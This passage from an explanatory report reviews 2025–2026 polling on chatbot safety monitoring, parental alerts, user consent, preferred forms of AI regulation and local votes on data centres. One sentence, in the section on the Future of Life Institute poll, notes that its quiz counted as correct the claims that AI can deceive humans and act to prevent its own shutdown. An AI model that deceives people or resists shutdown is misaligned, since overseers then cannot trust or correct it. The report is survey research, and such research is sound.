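American parents are even more favourable to alerts about their children. In February 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,511 parents of public school pupils for the National Parents Union, an advocacy group. *NPU Poll* (2026) reports that 85% wanted the law to require chatbots to alert parents if a child asks about potentially harmful or illegal behaviour. Republican and Democratic parents gave nearly the same answers.

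Each safeguard in the poll had the support of more than 79% of parents, which suggests that they had little prompting from the questions to consider the drawbacks. Only 56% believed their children used AI chatbots (Education Week, 2026), which means many parents were judging a service they did not think their child used. Parents would also receive the alerts. The poll did not include teenagers, and a teenager who asks a chatbot about being gay or about a violent father might answer differently.

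Parents may also expect alerts to work better than they do. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test by the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media. OpenAI disputed the findings. Some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert, so two alerts from 450 prompts is not a failure rate, but the absence of an alert does not show that a child is safe.

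### What people at risk of suicide want

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people whom safety monitoring is meant to protect. All 202 participants were Americans who had experienced serious mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in that time.

Participants ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person said and then show standard crisis resources. Immediately connecting the person to a human divided participants most, with 22% ranking it first and 25% ranking it last.

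Three of the six responses offered resources or handed the person over to someone else, and the other three kept the conversation going. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first group from that of the second. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or a handover. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30, those with such thoughts scored +0.54, and those with at least two signs of high risk scored +0.07.

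So the people at greatest risk were the least keen on outside help, though their near-zero score means they were evenly divided rather than opposed. The survey can't show why. Some may have had bad experiences of crisis care, and 21% of all participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One woman, for example, would have had nobody to look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if she had been admitted to a hospital.

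If such people learned that a chatbot could call someone, they might stop mentioning suicide to it. Research cited by Cheon and colleagues found that fear of forced treatment can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending cases of self-harm to crisis services, not to the police. Varadarajan's participants did not rank these two options or say whether they would accept an employee reading their chats. They rated the importance of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.3 out of 5, above emotional warmth at 4.0.

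### Checks by software and by people

None of these surveys asked whether people would prefer software or an employee to check their conversations. The closest evidence is Malki and colleagues' British survey, in which 25% worried about staff reading chats and 9% about AI being trained on them. People may mind human readers more than machines, but reading and training also have different purposes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a human reader.

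The choice is complicated by false alarms, which are common when software looks for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, that would be 1,500 people. If the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about one in eight alarms would be right.

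If the software contacted the police directly, officers might visit thousands of people who had written a crime story or quoted a song. Employees who checked the alarms first could prevent most of those visits, but they would have to read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never at risk. The real error rates may be better or worse. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher for planned mass violence, because it is much rarer than suicidal thinking.

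Cheon and colleagues require human review because software makes mistakes and a person should answer for the decision. Users who say they want "no humans reading my chats" might choose differently if they knew the alternative was an automatic call to the police. A useful vignette study would describe both arrangements and their error rates.

### Whether consent is informed

Companies usually rely on users' agreement to their terms, but what users think they have agreed to depends on how they think the service works. In Wang and colleagues' hotel-booking study, all 21 participants left OpenAI out when they drew where their words went from ChatGPT. If a user really believes that only the chatbot and the travel service receive her words, she thinks she has agreed to share them with different recipients from the real ones.

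Her consent may still be valid. A patient can consent to a blood test without knowing which company runs the laboratory. A missing fact undermines consent mainly when it would have changed the person's decision, and the two experiments do not show whether knowing about the provider would have done so. The ChatGPT stories did not say who passed on the conversations, so a participant could rate all 30 without ever thinking of OpenAI. Naming OpenAI in the study invitations made no difference. People may not care who runs the model, in which case their ignorance does little harm, or they may not have realised that the company running it can receive what they type.

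An experiment could tell these apart by asking people who receives their chats, correcting those who are wrong, and then letting everyone withdraw. If people who had just learned that the provider receives their chats withdrew more often than those who already knew, their earlier misunderstanding had mattered.

A third of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed about using chatbots for mental health wrongly thought that a medical privacy law protected their conversations. This mistake could clearly matter, because anyone who confided in a chatbot for that reason agreed to share information expecting a protection she didn't have.

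Even a well-informed user cannot find out what would lead a company to report her. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts decide whether it reports a user, or whether it tells the user afterwards. They also did not make clear which document takes precedence when a broad privacy policy and a narrower safety notice differ. Only OpenAI limited reports to cases of imminent physical danger, and only if its safety notice is read as overriding its privacy policy.

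### Explicit consent or a condition of service

Supporters of explicit consent argue that a company should ask users before monitoring their conversations, separately from the general terms, and respect a refusal. They reason that users write to get an answer, and monitoring uses their words for something else. They add that monitoring can lead to an arrest or a forced hospital stay, which is hard to undo, and that the company knows far more than the user about how it makes monitoring decisions.

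The best objection to voluntary monitoring is that a person planning an attack would refuse it, so it would miss many of the people it is meant to find. The possible victims have no say in that choice. Therapists face the same problem. Since the 1976 case *Tarasoff*, a California therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, whether or not the patient agrees.

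This reply is convincing for violence against others but much weaker for suicide, where the user is the person in danger. Adults could decide while they are well whether a chatbot should alert someone in a crisis, and whom. Some might refuse and later regret it. But Varadarajan's participants were so divided about a handover to a human that a single rule for everyone would go against the wishes of many of the people it is meant to help.

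The case for making monitoring a condition of service starts with protecting those possible victims. A provider that can see a threat has some responsibility to act on it, and people who dislike the condition can use another service or run a published model on their own computers. Polls suggest that most people, at least in Canada, want companies to report threats.

Critics can reply that such a choice is fair only if people know the condition and are able to refuse it. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she cannot pay for therapy has few alternatives, and running a model at home takes equipment and skill. A determined attacker has more reason to go to that trouble than she does, so monitoring may mostly catch people who were not hiding anything. The companies' terms also go well beyond what the polls asked about, so someone who wants companies to report planned shootings has not endorsed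 everything in those terms. Microsoft may report crimes against itself, and Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to property.

The objection is a good reason to narrow the condition, but not to abandon it. A company could limit reports to serious physical danger, have a person review each one, and publish in advance the kinds of facts that lead to a report. Medical confidentiality is similar, in that doctors do not need a dangerous patient's permission to warn others, but patients can find out beforehand that the exception exists. The ChatGPT experiment offers some support for this approach, because people who were told about the sharing minded it no more than those who were asked. The experiment did not test safety monitoring, but if the same is true there, many users might accept a narrow rule they knew about from the start and resent the same rule if they learned of it from a news report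 about an arrest.

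## Which forms of AI oversight people support

Most polling on AI concerns how society should oversee AI companies, rather than how those companies should oversee their customers, for example by scanning conversations and reporting dangerous users. Society could make companies pay for harm, require government tests or a licence before they release a model, bring in independent auditors, force them to disclose information, or leave them to regulate themselves. Towns can also refuse to allow data centres, as many American towns did in November 2026.

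### How many people want more regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026. In it, 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little", as did even 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

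Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 US adults from 20 to 23 February and found somewhat less support. According to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI.

The highest figures come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger rules. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Cawley (2026) reports in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought the industry needed regulatory guardrails. The margin of error in AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) is 4.2 points for the whole sample, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with Vanderbilt's result. "Guardrails" suggests protection from an accident, whereas "regulating" may remind people of bureaucracy. An advocacy group also has a reason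 to prefer wording that produces a high number.

### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

Some people seem to want more AI regulation while doubting that the government can regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February and found that 67% had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively". If 65% of the population want more regulation and 67% doubt that the government can regulate well, at least about a third must hold both views.

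The two views are compatible. Someone who thinks the government has done too little about AI has good reason to doubt that it regulates AI well. Similarly, people can want more policing because the police have failed to stop burglaries.

Confidence also depends on who is in power. The table shows the share of each party's supporters with little or no confidence:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
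|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden, a Democrat, to Donald Trump, a Republican. The Next Web suggests that people had noticed the government's failure to produce coherent rules. That may partly explain the low confidence, but it cannot explain why Republicans became more confident over the same period.

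Democrats are now the most likely to say that the government has done too little and the least confident that it can regulate effectively. At least half of them must hold both views. Many probably want AI rules in general but expect little from the Trump administration. This would also explain why the parties differed by 24 points on Annenberg's question, which leads people to judge the current government, but by only 5 points, in the other direction, on Vanderbilt's.

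How much distrust polls find also depends on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in March 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, while 44% had a lot or some. When Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" instead, 62% expressed distrust in 2024 and 67% did in 2026, so the 47% probably doesn't reflect a temporary rise in trust. People may trust their country more than its government.

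Slightly more Americans doubt the government than doubt the companies, yet people don't want to leave oversight to the companies. A person can doubt that the government is competent to oversee AI and still not want companies to oversee themselves.

### Testing, audits, disclosure and liability

People who agree that AI needs more regulation may want very different kinds. Much of the polling on specific rules comes from advocacy groups, and the results are easier to interpret for some kinds of oversight than others.

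Cawley reports that in AIPI's June poll, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. More wanted a guaranteed off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans) and agreed that companies should not build AI until it is controllable (84% and 83%). A ban on building uncontrollable AI was therefore more popular than testing, even though it would restrict companies much more and the government could hardly enforce it without tests. Respondents were probably thinking more about how desirable each goal sounded than about what the rule would require.

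The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tight control of advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of very powerful AI and lists of its possible benefits and risks, including human extinction. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Regulation like that of pharmaceuticals was also popular. This is a form of licensing, since drug companies need approval before selling a new medicine.

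*Independent audit.* In the same poll, people chose who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. This suggests that people respect independent experts, but auditors have a narrower job. They check whether a company has kept to a standard and do not normally decide whether it may build its product. The poll also had no question about who should choose and pay the auditor, which affects how independent an audit can be.

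*Disclosure.* Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 to pick the five most important principles for guiding AI research. Transparency, safety and accountability were among the most popular choices. But people who value transparency may still disagree about what companies should publish. The clearest evidence on a particular disclosure comes from Neumann and colleagues' small survey about system prompts, the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, in which 89% wanted at least some information about them.

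*Liability.* Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". About 65% agreed at least somewhat, and 11% disagreed. Some who agreed may have been blaming the program itself rather than asking the company to pay, so their answers may not show support for liability. In the blame experiments, people held careless developers heavily responsible but were not asked to compare liability with other forms of AI oversight. The EU has already enacted a form of AI liability in its new product liability rules.

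### How the wording of a question raises support

Some people tend to agree with any statement, especially if they have no strong opinion, so agree-or-disagree questions make support look higher than it is. These questions also let people approve of one measure after another without giving anything up.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, some people who work in AI supported two opposite policies. Unrestricted development had the support of 52% of them, the highest share of any group. Heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, so at least 52% must have supported that too. At least 4% therefore supported both, and the real overlap may be much larger.

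Eom's results show a milder conflict. About 42% agreed that generative AI systems can "only do what humans tell them to do", and 65% agreed that the systems should be held responsible, so at least 7% must have agreed with both. It is hard to see why a system that can only follow orders should be held responsible for following them, unless those people meant that somebody should be held responsible on its behalf.

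Offering a "not sure" option can lower the support a poll records. In January 2025, AIPI (2025) described a bill to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent, set up testing facilities and promote research. The description mentioned no cost or objection, but only 47% supported the bill, while 16% opposed it and 38% were not sure. Without the "not sure" option, a headline might have reported that three-quarters of people with an opinion were in favour, even though more than a third of respondents had no opinion.

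Small changes to a proposal can affect support as much as the form of the question. *Views of AI and data centers*, a December 2025 report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, compares two messages. The first accepted new data centres but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies pay their fair share. Its net score, favourable minus unfavourable answers, was +44. The second called for slowing or stopping the "rampant construction" of data centres and scored +4. The messages propose different policies, so the 40-point gap is not only an effect of wording. A pollster who tested only the first message could report great public concern about data centres without discovering how much weaker support was for slowing or stopping construction.

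### What people choose when they cannot have everything

Asking people to choose between two complete proposals avoids some of these problems, because they can't agree with everything. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg gave 14,239 people in seven countries this kind of choice (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender and education.

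Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied three features of every proposal:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

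People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but each by only about 3 points.

The gaps include the pairs, about 43% of them, in which both proposals had the same purpose or the same author, so the shared feature could not affect the choice. A 12-point gap overall means that people chose safety about 60% of the time when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation. They chose a government proposal over one from firms only about 53% of the time.

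That small preference for government was 3 to 4 points larger for the second and third topics people saw than for the first. This increase is about as large as the average preference, so people can have favoured government only slightly, if at all, on their first topic. Perhaps thinking about AI in several settings made them warier of leaving the rules to companies.

Before making these choices, the same people answered an ordinary agree-or-disagree question: "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The table compares their average answers, where 7 means strong agreement, with the choices they made:

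| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No significant difference | Government | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No significant difference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant difference | International |
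| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The first column is a poor guide to the others. Chinese respondents, for example, agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they had no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation. Regulation can also be meant to promote an industry, and a Chinese respondent who wanted that would have agreed with the general statement as readily as a German who wanted protection.

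People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of 4 on average, which Lundgren and Tallberg interpret as broad support for regulation. But people may also rate proposals generously when they give up nothing by doing so. The researchers attribute the high ratings from China to a habit of using the top of the scale, so they rely mainly on the choices.

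Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, private rules and national flexibility, fits public preferences least well. They consider the EU's AI Act, already in force, close to the most popular combination. The evidence is fairly strong on safety but much weaker on the choice between government and firms, since people were nearly evenly split and had no clear preference when the topic was the workplace.

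In these choices, "innovation" was an abstract thing to give up, and respondents weren't told that a rule would make a chatbot more expensive or delay a new medical tool. An experiment could randomly vary such drawbacks and measure how much people would accept in return for each kind of oversight.

### Whether beliefs about AI predict the oversight people want

People's beliefs about a service might plausibly affect which form of oversight they prefer. Someone who thinks a company can correct a chatbot's answer like an entry in a database might favour liability, because they would assume the company could easily have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks nobody really controls the model may prefer tests before release. People who expect employees to read their chats have an obvious reason to want rules on disclosure.

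No published study seems to have tested whether people's beliefs about where AI runs, who can read conversations or who can change a model are related to which oversight regime they choose. Eom and colleagues asked whether AI can do only what humans tell it, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between regimes, but neither survey covered both.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky, or who found its consequences for society unpredictable, preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did. These attitudes are about as close as the study comes to measuring beliefs about control, but a person can find AI's effect on jobs unpredictable and still think that OpenAI has complete control over ChatGPT.

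Perceived risk had less to do with who people wanted to write the rules, where knowledge of AI mattered more. The researchers tested whether people knew that face recognition uses AI, that Anthropic is an AI company, and that deepfakes are a feared result of AI. The 3,274 people who answered all three questions correctly preferred government to firms more strongly than everyone else did. People who trusted their government also leaned more towards government, while those who trusted technology companies still preferred government, but only slightly.

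These comparisons do not separate knowledge from education or age. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job also had a preference for government 8.6 points stronger than that of people with none of these. If such people know more about AI, their knowledge might have nothing to do with their preference. The researchers did not plan the comparisons of knowledge and trust in advance, and they warn that these comparisons are exploratory.

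After adjusting for other differences, people who knew more about AI still agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did people who saw it as risky. On the seven-point scale, agreement was about 0.6 points higher among people aged 65 or over than among those under 35, and about 0.7 points higher among people with a high level of education than among those with a low level. Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Knowledge of AI may therefore be linked to support for regulation in ways that age, education and trust do not explain, but the knowledge measured did not include how a service handles people's conversations.

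The poll for the Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern but has more serious problems. Bryson Gillette scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. People with high scores thought international scientific organisations should decide how to develop advanced AI, while those with low scores put the technology companies first. Low scorers were also more likely to be young, Republican and without a degree, and the poll reports no adjustment for these differences.

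Its score also mixes knowledge with alarm, because two of the correct answers are that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe that have a reason to want outsiders in charge, even if they know nothing else about AI. Unlike people who scored well, those who described themselves as advanced or expert users were more open to unrestricted development than average, with 46% in favour.

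Some low scorers may also have answered without paying attention. People who click at random get few factual questions right and spread their support over every policy, including ones that most people reject. This could make less informed people appear to trust technology companies more than they do.

Studies also disagree about the role of trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government supported both softer and stronger AI regulation more than others did. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, trust in government made no significant difference to how people answered the general question. The first study also found that people who trusted companies were less keen on strong rules, but this link disappeared once the analysis included how risky people thought AI was. Trusting a company may make its AI seem safer, and so make rules seem less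 necessary. Or people who see little danger in AI may find its makers easy to trust.

Learning about a risk may change the oversight people want more than learning how a service works does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research showing that support for regulation tended to rise when people learned of particular risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. It also notes that few people know much about existing efforts such as the EU's AI Act. So some may be calling for rules their governments have already passed.

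### The votes on data centres

A poll costs respondents nothing, but a town that turns away a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes. CNBC describes all 41 as restrictions. The breakdown by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, shows that 13 of them would have helped the industry or expressed support for it, and that voters rejected every one of those:

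| Voters approved | Number | Voters rejected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial bans | 12 | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Full bans | 5 | Rezoning land to allow data centres | 4 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Allowing data centres in one area | 1 |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Requirements for voter approval | 2 | | |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | | |
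| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | | |

The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory.

The votes are not a representative poll of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). As of September, Byrne (2026) had counted 38 measures scheduled for 2026, 31 of which had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (*Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Opponents had often already organised in these places, and towns where residents were happy with their data centre had little reason to hold a vote.

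Still, opposition extends well beyond these towns. Trapnell reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) found in a March survey that 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Annenberg found 49% opposed in roughly the same weeks, but 30% of its respondents chose a neutral answer. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, which is close to Gallup's figure.

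### Whether voters were judging AI or the local costs

The measures mostly concern land, water and electricity. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. That rule would apply equally to a large factory. Several other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, regardless of what the computers are used for. But those towns did not ban other large users of electricity, so the industry itself may have mattered to voters.

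Journalists mostly interpreted the results as a reaction to local harms. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger about utility bills and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control, but also concern about the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure.

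National surveys also show that people focus more on the drawbacks of data centres than on the benefits. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if someone proposed a data centre nearby. About 59% would think of higher energy or water prices, 50% of harm to the environment and 27% of jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reports that in Pew's January survey, 39% of Americans thought data centres were bad for the environment and 4% thought they were good for it.

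In November 2025, a Harvard and MIT survey conducted by YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of large project in their area. According to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), 40% supported a data centre and 32% opposed one. Car factories and online retailers' warehouses had more support, and petrochemical plants had less. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that people judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects. Data centres fell in the middle of the four, which suggests that people were not mainly voting against AI. However, the survey took place a year before the ballots, and opinion has since become more hostile.

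Changes in opinion during 2026 are the best evidence that people view data centres separately from AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a second survey of 1,320 citizens, conducted from 16 June to 19 July. Opposition to local data centres had risen from 49% to 61%, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had hardly changed, at 68%. If people opposed data centres mainly because they wanted more control over AI, the two figures should have risen together. However, people who already wanted regulation may have come to see a local data centre as something they could stop.

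AI plays some part in people's views of data centres. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far five factors had influenced their view: AI development, the local economy, the environment, local resources and residents' quality of life. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had. However, people who see a list of reasonable considerations may well say they thought about every one. When asked an open question, supporters wrote mainly about economic and civic themes.

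Researchers could measure how much AI affects opposition to a data center by describing the same building to everyone, with the same demand for water and power, and randomly telling people that its computers run chatbots, store hospital records or stream films. Any difference in opposition between the groups would be due to what they were told the computers do.

Even voters who wanted to restrain AI chose a limited measure. A town can vote to keep a company from building on its land, but the company can build or rent computers elsewhere. The vote does not affect who reads users' conversations with the AI, who can change the model or who pays when it causes harm.
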